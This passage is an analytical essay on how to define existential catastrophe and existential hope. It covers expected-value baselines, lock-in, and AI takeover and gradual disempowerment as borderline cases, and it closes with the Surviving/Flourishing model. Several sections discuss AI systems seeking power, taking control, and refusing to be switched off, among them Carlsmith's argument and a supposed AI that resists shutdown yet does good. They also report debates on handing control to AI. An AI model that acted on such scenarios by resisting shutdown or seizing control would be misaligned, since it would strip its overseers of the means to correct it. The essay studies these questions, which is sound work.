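Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed using objective probabilities, which don't change when somebody makes a discovery. In the online discussion, one of them suggested thinking of these as the probabilities that a well-informed but not perfectly informed outsider would assign. Greaves takes this option seriously. The probabilities of fundamental physics don't work here, because if physics is deterministic, whatever happens had a probability of 1 all along. But we also speak of chances at a larger scale, as when President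 Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. At that scale, a secretly permanent regime already has almost no chance of falling, so the discovery doesn't lower expected value. However, psychology, biology and political science might all give different chances, and Greaves finds it unclear which should count. She leans towards evidence and imaging as the less complicated choice.

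Greaves's choice creates a puzzle about past events. Suppose a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone has known this since. In 2023 people's probabilities already include the takeover, so supposing that it happened doesn't lower expected value, and it seems not to have been a catastrophe. Greaves suggests judging the takeover by the probabilities from before it happened, which makes it an existential catastrophe relative to 2010 even if it isn't one relative to 2023.

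### Why the loss should be permanent

Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent. She explains why with a deliberately unrealistic case called "Short-lived astronomical suffering". A powerful sadist creates more people this century than we would expect to live after 2200, and they all suffer unmitigated torture throughout their lives. But they have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 things return to normal. With enough victims, this could reduce expected value by as much as extinction would.

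The cases that worry people in practice make the whole of the future worse, not just one short period, and Greaves would exclude the sadist to keep attention on those cases. Excluding the sadist takes some care, because the sadist's actions will always have destroyed a large fraction of the value that people expected in the 2020s. So she suggests asking, for each later date, whether the future from that date onwards has lost a large fraction of its expected value. In the sadist's case, the future from 2200 onwards has lost none.

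A loss can be permanent in this sense without being irreversible. Greaves mentions irreversibility as a separate condition that one could add. The regime with a 1% chance of falling lowers the expected value of every later period, so its takeover still counts.

But from an impartial point of view, stopping the sadist matters just as much as preventing an extinction that would destroy the same amount of value. If only the extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, the term no longer covers everything that is equally bad. Greaves sees this as a trade-off, in which each added condition makes the definition more informative about the cases people care about but less simple and less widely applicable.

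### The same future against different baselines

Greaves measures a loss against the value expected beforehand. Suppose the future has an expected value of 0.15, on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 1, and an event then makes it certain that we will get 0.10. We have lost a third of the expected value, which is below both of her cut-offs, 50% and 90%. Compared with the best feasible future, however, we miss out on 90% of the value, which is far above the first cut-off and exactly equal to the second. With a 50% cut-off, the dictatorship is an existential catastrophe on both baselines, but this mediocre future is one only when measured against the best feasible future.

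Even the 0.15 we started with falls 85% short of the best feasible future. With a cut-off of 50%, we would be heading for an existential catastrophe before anything had gone wrong, and only a large improvement could prevent it. This can't happen on Greaves's baseline, where a future that turns out as we expected involves no loss. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), the supplement that introduced this scale, also compares futures with the best feasible one, but it sets its threshold so low that 0.10 is far from counting as a catastrophe.

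The essay *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks* is about futures in which humanity avoids extinction, collapse and dystopia but never fulfils its potential. For example, people might become wealthy by today's standards but never leave the solar system. If the galaxy could support a trillion times as many happy lives as exist today, this future would be nearly as bad as extinction compared with what was possible. The essay describes it as debatable whether such a future is an existential catastrophe, because it might technically count but isn't what people usually mean by the term.

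With expected value as the baseline, whether an event is an existential catastrophe depends on what people could have hoped for beforehand. If humanity has a one-in-three chance of settling the galaxy, an event that confines it to the solar system destroys almost all expected value. Staying there destroys nothing if humanity never had any real chance of leaving, even though people might live exactly the same lives in both futures. A reader of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report had doubts about this feature of expected value, because when an unlikely but enormously valuable future accounts for most of the expected value, an event that rules it out counts as a catastrophe even though the most likely future hasn't changed. Someone replied that Bostrom's concept is meant for just this kind of case.

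A third possible baseline appears in a January 2026 comment on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter companion to *Beyond Existential Risk*. The commenter thinks that most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects that move us away from the best outcomes would leave us with worlds less than 10% as good as worlds without any such lock-in, and therefore count as existential catastrophes. This amounts to a cut-off of a 90% loss, measured against worlds that escape lock-in rather than against current expected value, which is lower if a bad lock-in is already likely. Suppose that worlds without a bad lock-in are worth 0.5, worlds with one are worth 0.04, and the two are equally likely. The expected value is then 0.27. The lock-in causes a 92% loss relative to worlds that escape it, but only an 85% loss relative to the expected value. With a 90% cut-off, it is therefore a catastrophe on the commenter's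 baseline but not on Greaves's.

A baseline that moves with our expectations can also miss a gradual decline. If four unexpected setbacks each remove 30% of the remaining expected value, only 24% is left. None of the setbacks is an existential catastrophe by itself, even if the cut-off is a loss of 50%. One could treat all four as a single event, but then whether there was a catastrophe depends on how one divides up history.

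*Beyond Existential Risk* questions whether only drastic losses should matter. It proposes that altruists work on "grand challenges", meaning events where people's decisions change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. This threshold is 500 times lower than Greaves's more lenient cut-off, and it applies to gains as well as losses. An event that lowered expected value from 0.15 to 0.10 would easily qualify, without anyone having to decide whether it was an existential catastrophe.

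*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects to putting existential catastrophes on a linear scale of damage and treats them as a family of different endpoints. A large and healthy population might permanently lose all meaningful influence over its future, while a disaster that killed most people might leave the survivors able to rebuild. This is a good argument against measuring severity by the number of deaths. It has less force against expected value, which can include freedom and the chance of recovery if one thinks they matter. But a single expected-value figure doesn't show what has gone wrong, which someone trying to prevent a disaster needs to know.

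### Existential hope

If an event can destroy most of the future's expected value, another event might greatly increase it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential eucatastrophe as an event that leaves much more expected value than there was before. The word "eucatastrophe" comes from J. R. R. Tolkien, who used it for the sudden turn for the better at the end of many fairy tales. Existential hope is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe, just as existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe. In the comments on *Increasing Existential Hope as an Effective Cause*, Cotton-Barratt explained that earlier drafts had used only "existential eucatastrophe", but most people would see "catastrophe" in it and assume it meant something bad.

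The origin of life was probably a eucatastrophe, since the expected value of the Earth's future may have become much larger when it happened. The rise of multicellular life and of intelligence may also have been eucatastrophes, if they weren't inevitable. Greaves adds the industrial revolution, and mentions space settlement, human enhancement and friendly advanced AI as possible future examples. If humanity escaped from the regime with the slight chance of escape, a catastrophe would have been followed by a eucatastrophe. Greaves likes this description because it explains why people should have tried so hard to prevent the regime's takeover, even though it turned out much less badly than they had reason to expect.

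For Greaves, a eucatastrophe must at least roughly double expected value. If the best feasible future is worth 1, this becomes practically impossible once expected value is well above 0.5. People with very good prospects can therefore still suffer an existential catastrophe but can't realistically experience a eucatastrophe.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord remark that Bostrom's definition already covers eucatastrophes in a way. Its standard of comparison is the best future we could hope for, so never bringing about a eucatastrophe also counts as a catastrophe. On that reading, someone who tries to prevent existential catastrophe is already trying to bring about an excellent future. But they find it more natural to think about events than about things that don't happen. If life never arises on a planet where it could have, they would rather say that the planet missed a eucatastrophe than that it had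 a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

They suggest that some people reduce existential risk by averting specific threats, while others increase existential hope by steering towards a world that is well prepared for whatever comes. Greaves finds the connection between preparation and hope obscure. If what comes is more danger, preparing for it is an indirect way of reducing existential risk. Cotton-Barratt's own examples overlap in the same way. *Increasing Existential Hope as an Effective Cause* gives making governments plan further ahead as one way to increase hope, and notes that the benefit might come from lower existential risk.

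### One action, two descriptions

Greaves uses a simple model to show why existential risk and existential hope overlap. In the model, S is some good state of the world and not-S is its absence. The future is much better in expectation with S than without it, but even without S it is much better than extinction. For illustration, suppose S is worth 1, not-S 0.2 and extinction 0. If S has a probability of 30%, expected value is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. Getting S would raise this to 1, an increase of 127%, and missing it would lower it to 0.2, a loss of 55%. Both changes exceed a threshold α of 50%, so S is a eucatastrophe and not-S is an existential catastrophe. Making S more likely therefore both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope.

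Only one of the two descriptions applies when S is already very likely or very unlikely. If S has a probability of 95%, expected value is 0.96. Missing S would lower it by 79%, but getting S would raise it by only 4%, because expected value is already close to the value of S. Not-S is then an existential catastrophe, but S isn't a eucatastrophe. When S is very unlikely, S is a eucatastrophe, but not-S isn't an existential catastrophe.

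| Probability of S | Expected value | Change if S happens | Change if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.24 | +317% | −17% |
| 30% | 0.44 | +127% | −55% |
| 95% | 0.96 | +4% | −79% |

In each row, making S one percentage point more likely raises expected value by 0.008. Suppose one altruist does this in a world where S has a 5% chance, and another does it in a world where S has a 95% chance. They do equal amounts of good, but the first increases existential hope and the second reduces existential risk. So these labels are a poor guide to which work is more valuable.

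The results also depend on α. With a cut-off of 90%, none of the losses in the table is an existential catastrophe. Not-S would count as one only if it were worth less than about 0.03 when S has a 30% chance, or less than about 0.095 when S has a 95% chance. With only the cut-off changed, making S more likely in the middle row would increase existential hope without reducing existential risk at all.

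Greaves notes another exception, which depends on what counts as an event. The founding of the first self-sufficient settlement beyond Earth would naturally count as one, but never founding a settlement is not an event in the same sense, because it doesn't happen at any particular moment. One might therefore call space settlement a eucatastrophe without calling the failure to settle space a catastrophe, however much value is lost. But an event that made settlement much less likely, such as a war that destroyed the necessary technology, could still be an existential catastrophe.

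## Permanent disempowerment and bad lock-in as borderline cases

If an AI takes control of the world and humans never get it back, someone who calls this an existential catastrophe could have four different losses in mind: the death of all humans, the end of intelligent life from Earth, the loss of human control, or the loss of most of the future's value. These losses can happen separately, as six possible futures show. They look like a single event in the best-known story about AI takeover because the machine kills everyone and does nothing worthwhile afterwards.

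| Future | Do humans die out? | Does Earth-originating intelligent life end? | Do humans lose control? | Is most value lost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone and builds nothing of worth | Yes | Not while the AI keeps running | Yes | Yes |
| AI keeps humans alive as we keep giant pandas | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI replaces humans and creates vast numbers of beings with good lives | Yes | No | Yes | No, if good lives are what matters |
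| A human dictator rules for ever | No | No | Everyone but the dictator does | Depends on the dictator |
| Humans live comfortably but control a tiny share of cosmic resources | No | No | Over almost everything | Depends on what happens to the rest |
| Humans knowingly hand decisions to AI that governs well | No | No | Yes, by choice | No, unless control matters a great deal in itself |

The other three columns don't determine the answers about value. Humans die out and lose control both in the future where the AI builds nothing of worth and in the one where it creates vast numbers of good lives, but only the first is nearly worthless. Humans survive without control both in the panda future from *Beyond Existential Risk* and in the one where an AI governs well. The panda future has almost no value by stipulation, while the well-governed one might have a great deal.

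The dictator's row also depends on whom we mean by "humans", because almost everyone has lost control but one human still has it. The dictatorship counts as permanent disempowerment if the term means that nearly all people lose any say in the future, but not if it means that humanity as a whole loses control to something else.

### Why a takeover need not end intelligent life

An AI capable of taking the world from us would be intelligent and would come from Earth, so Earth-originating intelligent life would continue as long as the AI kept running after the last human died. Killing us wouldn't necessarily endanger the AI. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that AI systems might need very different conditions from humans, be immune to biological weapons and be able to back themselves up.

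Intelligent life could still end if the AI killed us before it could run power stations and chip factories without us, or if it switched itself off after finishing some task. Greaves's definition requires sentience, so a takeover by non-sentient machines could count as extinction however long they lasted.

*Beyond Existential Risk* distinguishes human extinction from the end of civilisation to argue against the view that only extinction has lasting effects. On that view, the effects of even global dictatorships, world wars and radical changes in values eventually fade, so the only way to help the far future is to keep civilisation going. The resulting rule, which the paper calls Max-PS, is to maximise the probability that human-originating civilisation survives. An AI takeover might kill every human, but the civilisation that humans started would continue. The paper therefore infers that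 Max-PS would not lead anyone to work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals we intend, although alignment is the highest priority that Ord lists in *The Precipice*.

This inference assumes that the AI would last. Someone following Max-PS would still have a reason to work on alignment if misaligned AI were likely to destroy itself, or if aligned AI would protect civilisation from other threats, such as engineered pandemics. But a civilisation of machines with backups in many places might outlast ours. In that case Max-PS would favour the takeover, which is surely not what most people mean when they say that humanity should survive.

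### How a future could become permanent

History supports the view that the effects of anything short of extinction will eventually fade. Dictators die, their successors choose different policies, and officials stop obeying orders. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes two ways technology could end this pattern and produce lock-in.

One way to lock in a set of institutions is to have artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a human can, enforce them. Unlike human officials, an AGI upholding a constitution can make exact copies of itself, store backups in several places and reload the original version to check that its goals haven't changed. Humans could use AGI to enforce their own rules, or AGI systems could set up a government that serves their own goals.

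AI would also let rulers automate the work of police and soldiers, whose cooperation every tyranny so far has needed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services, and these people can refuse orders or join a coup. A state with good enough AI could also predict unrest and stop it before it spreads.

The other way values could be locked in is through the settlement of space. Star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, because it is hard to hit a particular target from light-years away. Defenders could also put up clouds of protective dust, or threaten to destroy whatever an attacker hoped to capture. If defenders do have the advantage, whoever first settles a star system may keep it indefinitely, even against a much richer enemy, and their values would last as long as they held it.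 Nobody can test this yet, and if attackers turned out to have the advantage, territory might go on changing hands.

Neither technology has to exist when the decisive events happen. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical dictator who is at first secure for only ten years, but uses them to find ways of staying in power for another twenty. If AGI arrives within those twenty years, the dictator can make the regime permanent. For reasons like these, the paper rates lock-in this century as reasonably likely, and at least as likely as extinction.

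These mechanisms preserve any values built into them, good or bad. An AGI could enforce a constitution that guarantees decent treatment for every sentient being, or one that requires the worship of a single leader.

*Beyond Existential Risk* rejects a general version of one argument for expecting a dictator's world to turn out fairly well. The argument is that selfish wants tend to be ones that can be satisfied with limited resources. Someone who owned billions of star systems would have little personal use for another one, so even a weak wish to do good might decide how they used nearly all of their resources. But some selfish wants have no limit, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to collect star systems for the sake of collecting. A dictator with a sincere but mistaken morality might build endless temples, and one who suspected that moral arguments would be persuasive could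 arrange never to hear them.

A mediocre future can be locked in without a dictator. Suppose that several groups permanently divide up space, that the groups who use their resources in the best way get 30% of all resources, and that the others create almost nothing of value. If value adds up across star systems, this future is worth about 0.3, where the best feasible future is worth 1. Whether it is an existential catastrophe again depends on the baseline. With a cut-off of 50% of the baseline, it is a catastrophe relative to the best feasible future (0.3 is below 0.5), but not relative to an expected value of 0.45 (0.3 is above 0.225). The result would be worse if some of the other groups used their territory to create suffering.

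Locking in a world worth 0.8 would be a great improvement on an expected value of 0.45, but it would also rule out anything better that people might have discovered later. MacAskill thinks we should assume that we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures look like, and that committing to a particular vision today would be a great mistake. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that major international treaties include clauses requiring governments to reauthorise them explicitly, so that an early decision doesn't become permanent by default.

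### The step from lost control to lost value

"Humans lose control" and "most value is lost" are separate claims. To infer the second from the first, we need the premise that whoever or whatever controls the future instead of us is likely to make it much worse than we would. Discussions of AI takeover often leave this premise out, perhaps because it seems obvious.

Carlsmith states it openly. His report is about AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how they could gain power over people. He argues in six steps that such systems might cause an existential catastrophe by 2070:

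- It will be possible and affordable to build them (65%).
- There will be strong incentives to do so (80%).
- It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some of them will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, such as more than a trillion dollars' worth (65%).
- This will grow until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).
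- The disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The first five multiply to about 5.4%, which is Carlsmith's implied probability that AI permanently disempowers humanity in this way. The last step, from lost control to lost value, lowers this only to about 5.1%, which he reports as roughly 5%. Someone who gave that step 50% but accepted his other figures would get 2.7%, while agreeing with him about how likely AI is to permanently disempower humanity. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also treats permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe as separate claims.

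In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report, raising his overall estimate to more than 10%. He said his probabilities had shifted but gave no new figure for any single step, so the note doesn't show whether he still thought 95% was right for the last one. He had written that he hadn't thought about that figure very much.

Carlsmith's main example of how the last step could be false is that all sufficiently intelligent minds might end up with similar goals, perhaps because some goals are objectively right and any mind that understands this will adopt them. It might then not matter much who was in charge. Carlsmith thinks this is a bad reason for optimism. If you program an AI to lose at chess, he says, making it more intelligent won't lead it to see that it ought to win, or that it ought to reduce poverty instead.

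Other grounds for optimism are harder to dismiss. The AI systems that took over might be conscious and enjoy their existence, or might be partly aligned with us and keep some of what we value. An AI that had learned most of human morality but refused to be switched off could take over the world and still create something good. Carlsmith mentions such possibilities without examining them in detail, and they matter more to the last step of his argument than his chess example does.

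Some people go further. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, heard people in San Francisco say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took our place, though she thinks this view is uncommon. Totalists who care only about the sum of welfare can't reject it in principle, but they can doubt that the replacements would be better off than we are, or would feel anything at all. For those who want to conserve humanity as something valuable that already exists, replacing us would be a loss however happy our replacements were.

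Carlsmith's 95% applies only to disempowerment that misaligned AI systems impose on us. He says that sharing power with AI might be the right path if people choose it knowingly. His figure therefore doesn't apply to the dictator, or to people who decide to hand over control. It also doesn't carry over directly to a world where humans lose control without any AI trying to take it.

### Losing control without a takeover

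*Gradual Disempowerment* describes such a world. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well, partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies produce what people want because people can pay for it, mainly with wages, which companies pay because they need people's work.

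If AI replaces human labour, this connection breaks. A firm that keeps close human supervision loses to competitors that let AI decide, and a government that relies on human officials may fall behind one that doesn't. States that get most of their revenue from taxes on AI profits have less reason to keep citizens educated, prosperous or free. The paper compares them to countries that rely on oil revenue and so depend less on their own people. In this scenario, humans lose their influence even though no AI system has planned to take it, and each system may be doing what its owner asked.

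Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed the problem and used one institution to correct another, this could make the remaining institutions less reliable. If AI took everyone's job, for example, the state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. But citizens who once supported the state through their taxes would then depend on it and have less power to influence it.

The paper makes two arguments connecting humans' loss of influence to existential catastrophe. The first concerns what it calls absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet their basic needs in a rich economy. AI systems might outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, and markets might stop supplying goods that only humans need. This could end in human extinction. Even if some people survived, one could reasonably call the result a catastrophe, at least if the AI economy created nothing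 of value.

The second argument concerns relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich and comfortable but their share of influence shrinks towards zero. Kulveit and colleagues say this would be an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life fell below today's level, because humanity could no longer direct economic resources towards its own goals. This matches the future in the table where humans are comfortable but have a tiny share of the cosmos.

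Whether that future has lost most of its value depends on what happens to everything humans don't control. Suppose people keep one star system out of the roughly 10^22 that *Beyond Existential Risk* counts as accessible, and AI systems use the rest for calculations that benefit nobody. If value grows in proportion to the number of good lives, the human part is worth a tiny fraction of what was possible. If the AI systems instead fill the rest with flourishing minds, the future might be nearly as good as it could be, even though humans would own very little of it.

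Views on which value has an upper limit give a third answer. A hundred billion wonderfully happy and free people might be close to the limit, in which case what happened to the other star systems would matter much less, as long as nobody suffered there. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that common sense tends to support such views. Hardly anyone would give up such a society for a 0.1% chance of an even better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. But the paper also raises serious problems for these views, including that they make the value of what we do today depend on how well distant aliens are doing.

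Kulveit and colleagues don't choose between these answers. They use "alignment" to mean how well a system satisfies what humans want, and they set aside whether the result is ethical or just. Their argument therefore more directly supports the conclusion that humans would lose what they want than the conclusion that the universe would lose most of its possible value. Someone who thinks humans might use the cosmos badly, or that AI systems might use it well, can accept the whole account of how humans would lose influence and still doubt that this loss would be an existential catastrophe.

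*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that AI keeps improving without interruption while humans gradually lose power. One could doubt this, because societies in which most people have lost their income and political influence might become too unstable to keep building better AI. If progress stalled, people might keep some of their leverage. This is a reason to think disempowerment is less likely, but it doesn't make it any less bad if it happens.

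In 2026 some people in the AI industry seemed to expect disempowerment without extinction. Teslo describes an employee of a large AI lab who sees disempowerment as humanity's only option after superintelligence, but still thinks it much better than everyone dying. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, believes that much of the industry thinks this way. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he explained that people share an intuition that AI will inevitably take over running society, without agreeing that this is good. Ball urged his audience to reject the idea in a lecture that he adapted into the essay *The Silent Consensus* (2026).

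These reports are evidence of what insiders believe, but weaker evidence that those beliefs are right, since colleagues can pick up an intuition from each other. *Gradual Disempowerment* does give an argument, based on competitive pressures, but the same pressures make it doubtful that humans would stay comfortable for long. If AI systems keep outcompeting humans for resources, relative disempowerment may become absolute unless something protects what people have left.

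### Whether human control matters in itself

In November 2026, AI companies and politicians argued publicly about whether people should ever deliberately give up control. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. A company spokesperson responded that Anthropic trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

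As Mills describes the case for handing over control to AI, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational, or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Teslo quotes a stronger version from the writer Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's if people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned.

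Someone who cares only about results can still reject this conclusion. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI is benevolent. Self-driving cars make millions of journeys, so people can compare their accident rates with those of human drivers and take them off the road if they do badly. But there is only one civilisation, and nobody could reverse a permanent handover after discovering a mistake. On this view, human control is valuable as a way of correcting errors. It would matter much less if people could be certain that the AI would govern well, which is an assumption built into the table's last future.

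The comparison with cars is also weak because a self-driving car decides how to get somewhere, while the passenger still decides where to go. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar distinction when he replied to the report. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he opposes handing governance to AI but has a more mixed view of letting it drive cars, design cancer drugs or write entire software programs, which in many cases would save lives. The distinction is less clear when a government accepts nearly every recommendation an AI makes and nobody there really understands the alternatives.

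Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei also compared handing control to AI with autocracy, saying that even if a central authority made decisions more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Axios stood by its original report. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's writing and statements by other Anthropic leaders support the opposite reading.

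Several of Amodei's rivals also defended human control. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a handover of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a terrible idea. Amodei accused unnamed competitors of repeating slogans about human agency without doing anything different in their products. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, appealed to the Book of Genesis, in which God gives humanity dominion over the Earth, an argument that applies however well an AI would govern.

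The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The reason he gave was that AI is approaching a dangerous tipping point where it could improve itself without human direction (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). This is a good reason to keep control while the danger lasts, but it doesn't by itself support "always", which would cover a distant future in which people had excellent evidence that an AI governed better than they did.

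Keeping humans in control "always" may also be morally wrong. Carlsmith thinks that sufficiently sophisticated AI systems may matter morally and may eventually have just claims to political rights and autonomy. If so, permanent human control could deny those claims forever. He doesn't think humans have a deep right to power over the AI systems they build, but he wants us to avoid losing control before we are mature enough to understand the options and choose wisely between them. His view makes it important that people choose any handover of control, but it doesn't settle whether they should hand it over.

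A choice to hand over control permanently also binds people who haven't been born yet. Teslo asks what role the consent of most of humanity would play, and future generations couldn't consent at all. This objection would be much weaker if they could take control back whenever they liked, but then humanity would only have delegated its decisions, as voters do when they elect a government, and wouldn't be permanently disempowered.

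Longtermist work on the value of the future mostly leaves this question open. MacAskill explicitly sets aside whether a great future requires a just or legitimate process as well as a good outcome. He writes that a society run by AI systems could be near-best if those systems converged on the right moral view and acted on it, though his model counts permanent disempowerment, like extinction, as a failure to survive. Greaves's definition could include the value of control, because she allows that a large enough loss of something other than welfare could in principle be an existential catastrophe.

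Whether a well-governed handover to an AI is an existential catastrophe depends on how much human control matters in itself. Suppose that, on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 1, the future has an expected value of 0.45 if humans stay in charge, and the AI would produce a future worth 0.6 if we ignore the loss of control. If a catastrophe must destroy more than 50% of expected value, the handover is a catastrophe only if it brings the value below 0.225. The loss of control would then have to subtract more than 0.375, over a third of the value of the best feasible future. Someone could think control matters a great deal without thinking it matters that much.

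Amodei's statement that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security could be a claim about what people are permitted to do, rather than about how valuable control is. It would then resemble the view that a coup is wrong even if the new rulers would govern better. On this reading, handing over control could be a serious wrong without being an existential catastrophe.

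## The Surviving and Flourishing model, and how its threshold decides the comparison

Anyone who compares survival with flourishing numerically has to classify each of these borderline futures under one or the other. MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell do this with a model in the supplement that Forethought published in August 2025. The scale again puts extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. Which problem looks bigger in the model depends heavily on how bad a future must be to count as a failure to survive.

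### How the model works

MacAskill and Trammell first divide the expected value of an action into its effects before 2100 and its effects afterwards. They set the earlier part aside, because if longtermism is right, the best action overall must be close to the best for the later part. They then divide the later part according to whether we survive this century:

EV(future) = P(survive) × EV(future if we survive) + P(don't survive) × EV(future if we don't)

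Suppose failing to survive means that something has happened by 2100 that locks us into a future worth exactly 0. The last term is then 0, so only the first remains.

But a civilisation could get through this century and end in the next. MacAskill and Trammell therefore ask whether it also lasts for a much longer time, such as a billion years. If it doesn't, it achieves so little of what it could have achieved that they treat its value as 0 as well. This leaves three numbers to multiply: the chance of surviving this century, the chance of surviving later centuries if we survive this one, and the expected value of the future if we do both. They assume that nothing we do now affects the chance of surviving later centuries. A number that stays the same whatever we do can't affect which action is best, so they drop it and get

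EV ≈ S × F

S, or Surviving, is the probability of getting through this century without a near-total loss of value. F, or Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if we survive both this century and later ones.

Because of the dropped number, S × F isn't the expected value of the future. If a civilisation that survived this century had only a 50% chance of surviving the later ones, the expected value would be half of S × F for every option. MacAskill made much the same point when a reader of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill 2025), the post that announced the *Better Futures* series, objected that getting through one century isn't enough if we go extinct later. He replied that later risks reduce the value of raising S and the value of raising F equally, so they don't affect the comparison. He added that if we can reduce later risks, the ways to do it,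 such as making human decision-making wiser, look more like work on Flourishing. Another reader thought that settling other planets would reduce later risks more reliably, and that it doesn't look much like work on Flourishing.

The model also assumes that F is positive. If the futures in which we survive were bad on average, raising S would make things worse.

### Why non-flourishing can look 36 times larger

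MacAskill and Trammell illustrate the model with S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, which gives an expected value of 0.08. MacAskill's own estimate of S is slightly above 0.8. In a reply on the LessWrong copy of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he put the risk a little below 20%, and said this includes being locked into a near-worthless future as well as extinction.

Raising S by one percentage point would add 0.001 to the expected value, and raising F by one percentage point would add 0.008, eight times as much. MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare what happens when each problem shrinks by the same proportion. The shortfall in survival is 0.2 and the shortfall in flourishing is 0.9. Reducing the first by 1% adds 0.0002, and reducing the other by 1% adds 0.0072, which is 36 times as much. The ratio is the same if both problems disappear completely, since eliminating the risk of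 not surviving would add 0.02 and making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would add 0.72. In general, the ratio is

R = S(1 − F) / ((1 − S)F)

With these numbers, S/(1 − S) is 4 and (1 − F)/F is 9, so R, their product, is 36. Because the two parts multiply, R rises very fast as S approaches 1 and F approaches 0. It is 361 if S is 0.95 and F is 0.05, and 9,801 if S is 0.99 and F is 0.01. At the other end of the range MacAskill and Trammell consider reasonable, where S is 0.65 and F is 0.5, R is only 1.9. They guess that R is about 100.

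MacAskill and Trammell also guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving, but 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. They think these roughly cancel out, which leaves R as the main reason to favour work on Flourishing. At an R of 36, raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would be as good as entirely eliminating the risk of not surviving.

MacAskill and Trammell give another argument that survival work is worth less than it seems. If you prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, you probably live in a world prone to catastrophes, and such a world may be bad in other ways too. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a Flourishing of 0.19, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a Flourishing of 0.01. Someone who has just prevented a catastrophe should be 95% confident that the world is badly run and expect a Flourishing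 of only 0.019.

They compare this with 0.1, the average of the two worlds, and conclude that saving the world is about five times less valuable than it first appears. But they define F as the value of the future given that we survive. The well-run world survives more often, so F in this example is about 0.12, and the gap is slightly larger than they say.

The argument depends on danger and bad government going together, which one reader of the announcement doubted. The reader argued that competition between companies and between countries makes AI more dangerous but has also driven much of human progress, so a world that only just survives might have an unusually good future. MacAskill agreed that competition has worked well in the past but thought it very unclear whether it would still do so after AGI.

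### From zero to nearly zero

If only a future worth exactly 0 counted as a failure to survive, little except extinction would qualify. A misaligned AI that took over the world would probably create something of slight value, so preventing the takeover would count as work on Flourishing. MacAskill and Trammell point out that almost everything else longtermists currently do would count as work on Flourishing too. Flourishing would then look far more important than Surviving, but only because it would include nearly all existing survival work.

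They avoid this by counting a future as near zero if its value is between −0.001 and 0.001. We then survive this century if nothing happens during it that practically guarantees a near-zero future. The model remains almost exact, because the futures it now treats as worth 0 are worth almost nothing. MacAskill and Trammell believe that people actually use "existential catastrophe" this way, and that someone who follows Maxipok might aim only to raise S.

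The same problem arises if there are aliens. Suppose a worthless AI spreads through space and takes resources that aliens would have used well. Earth-originating intelligent life has then made the universe much worse, so the value of this future is far below 0, and by the definition we have "survived". MacAskill and Trammell write that they don't want to win the argument "simply by reclassifying attempts to prevent AI takeover". For this comparison, they suggest moving the zero point so that a takeover by non-sentient AI with a worthless goal, such as making paperclips, is worth 0.

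They admit in a footnote to the supplement that their definition can be unintuitive, because some AI takeovers and human coups count as failures to survive and others as futures with low Flourishing. They considered separating futures that humans control from futures that they don't, but found the boundary very blurry. That boundary also wouldn't work in the model, which needs failures to survive to have a value close to 0, because a future without human control may not. They think some people should work on improving such futures.

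MacAskill's introductory essay uses the looser wording "extinction or permanent disempowerment". This is presumably only a quick explanation, since a note to the same sentence gives the definition in terms of value. But a reader who takes that wording literally will classify several futures differently.

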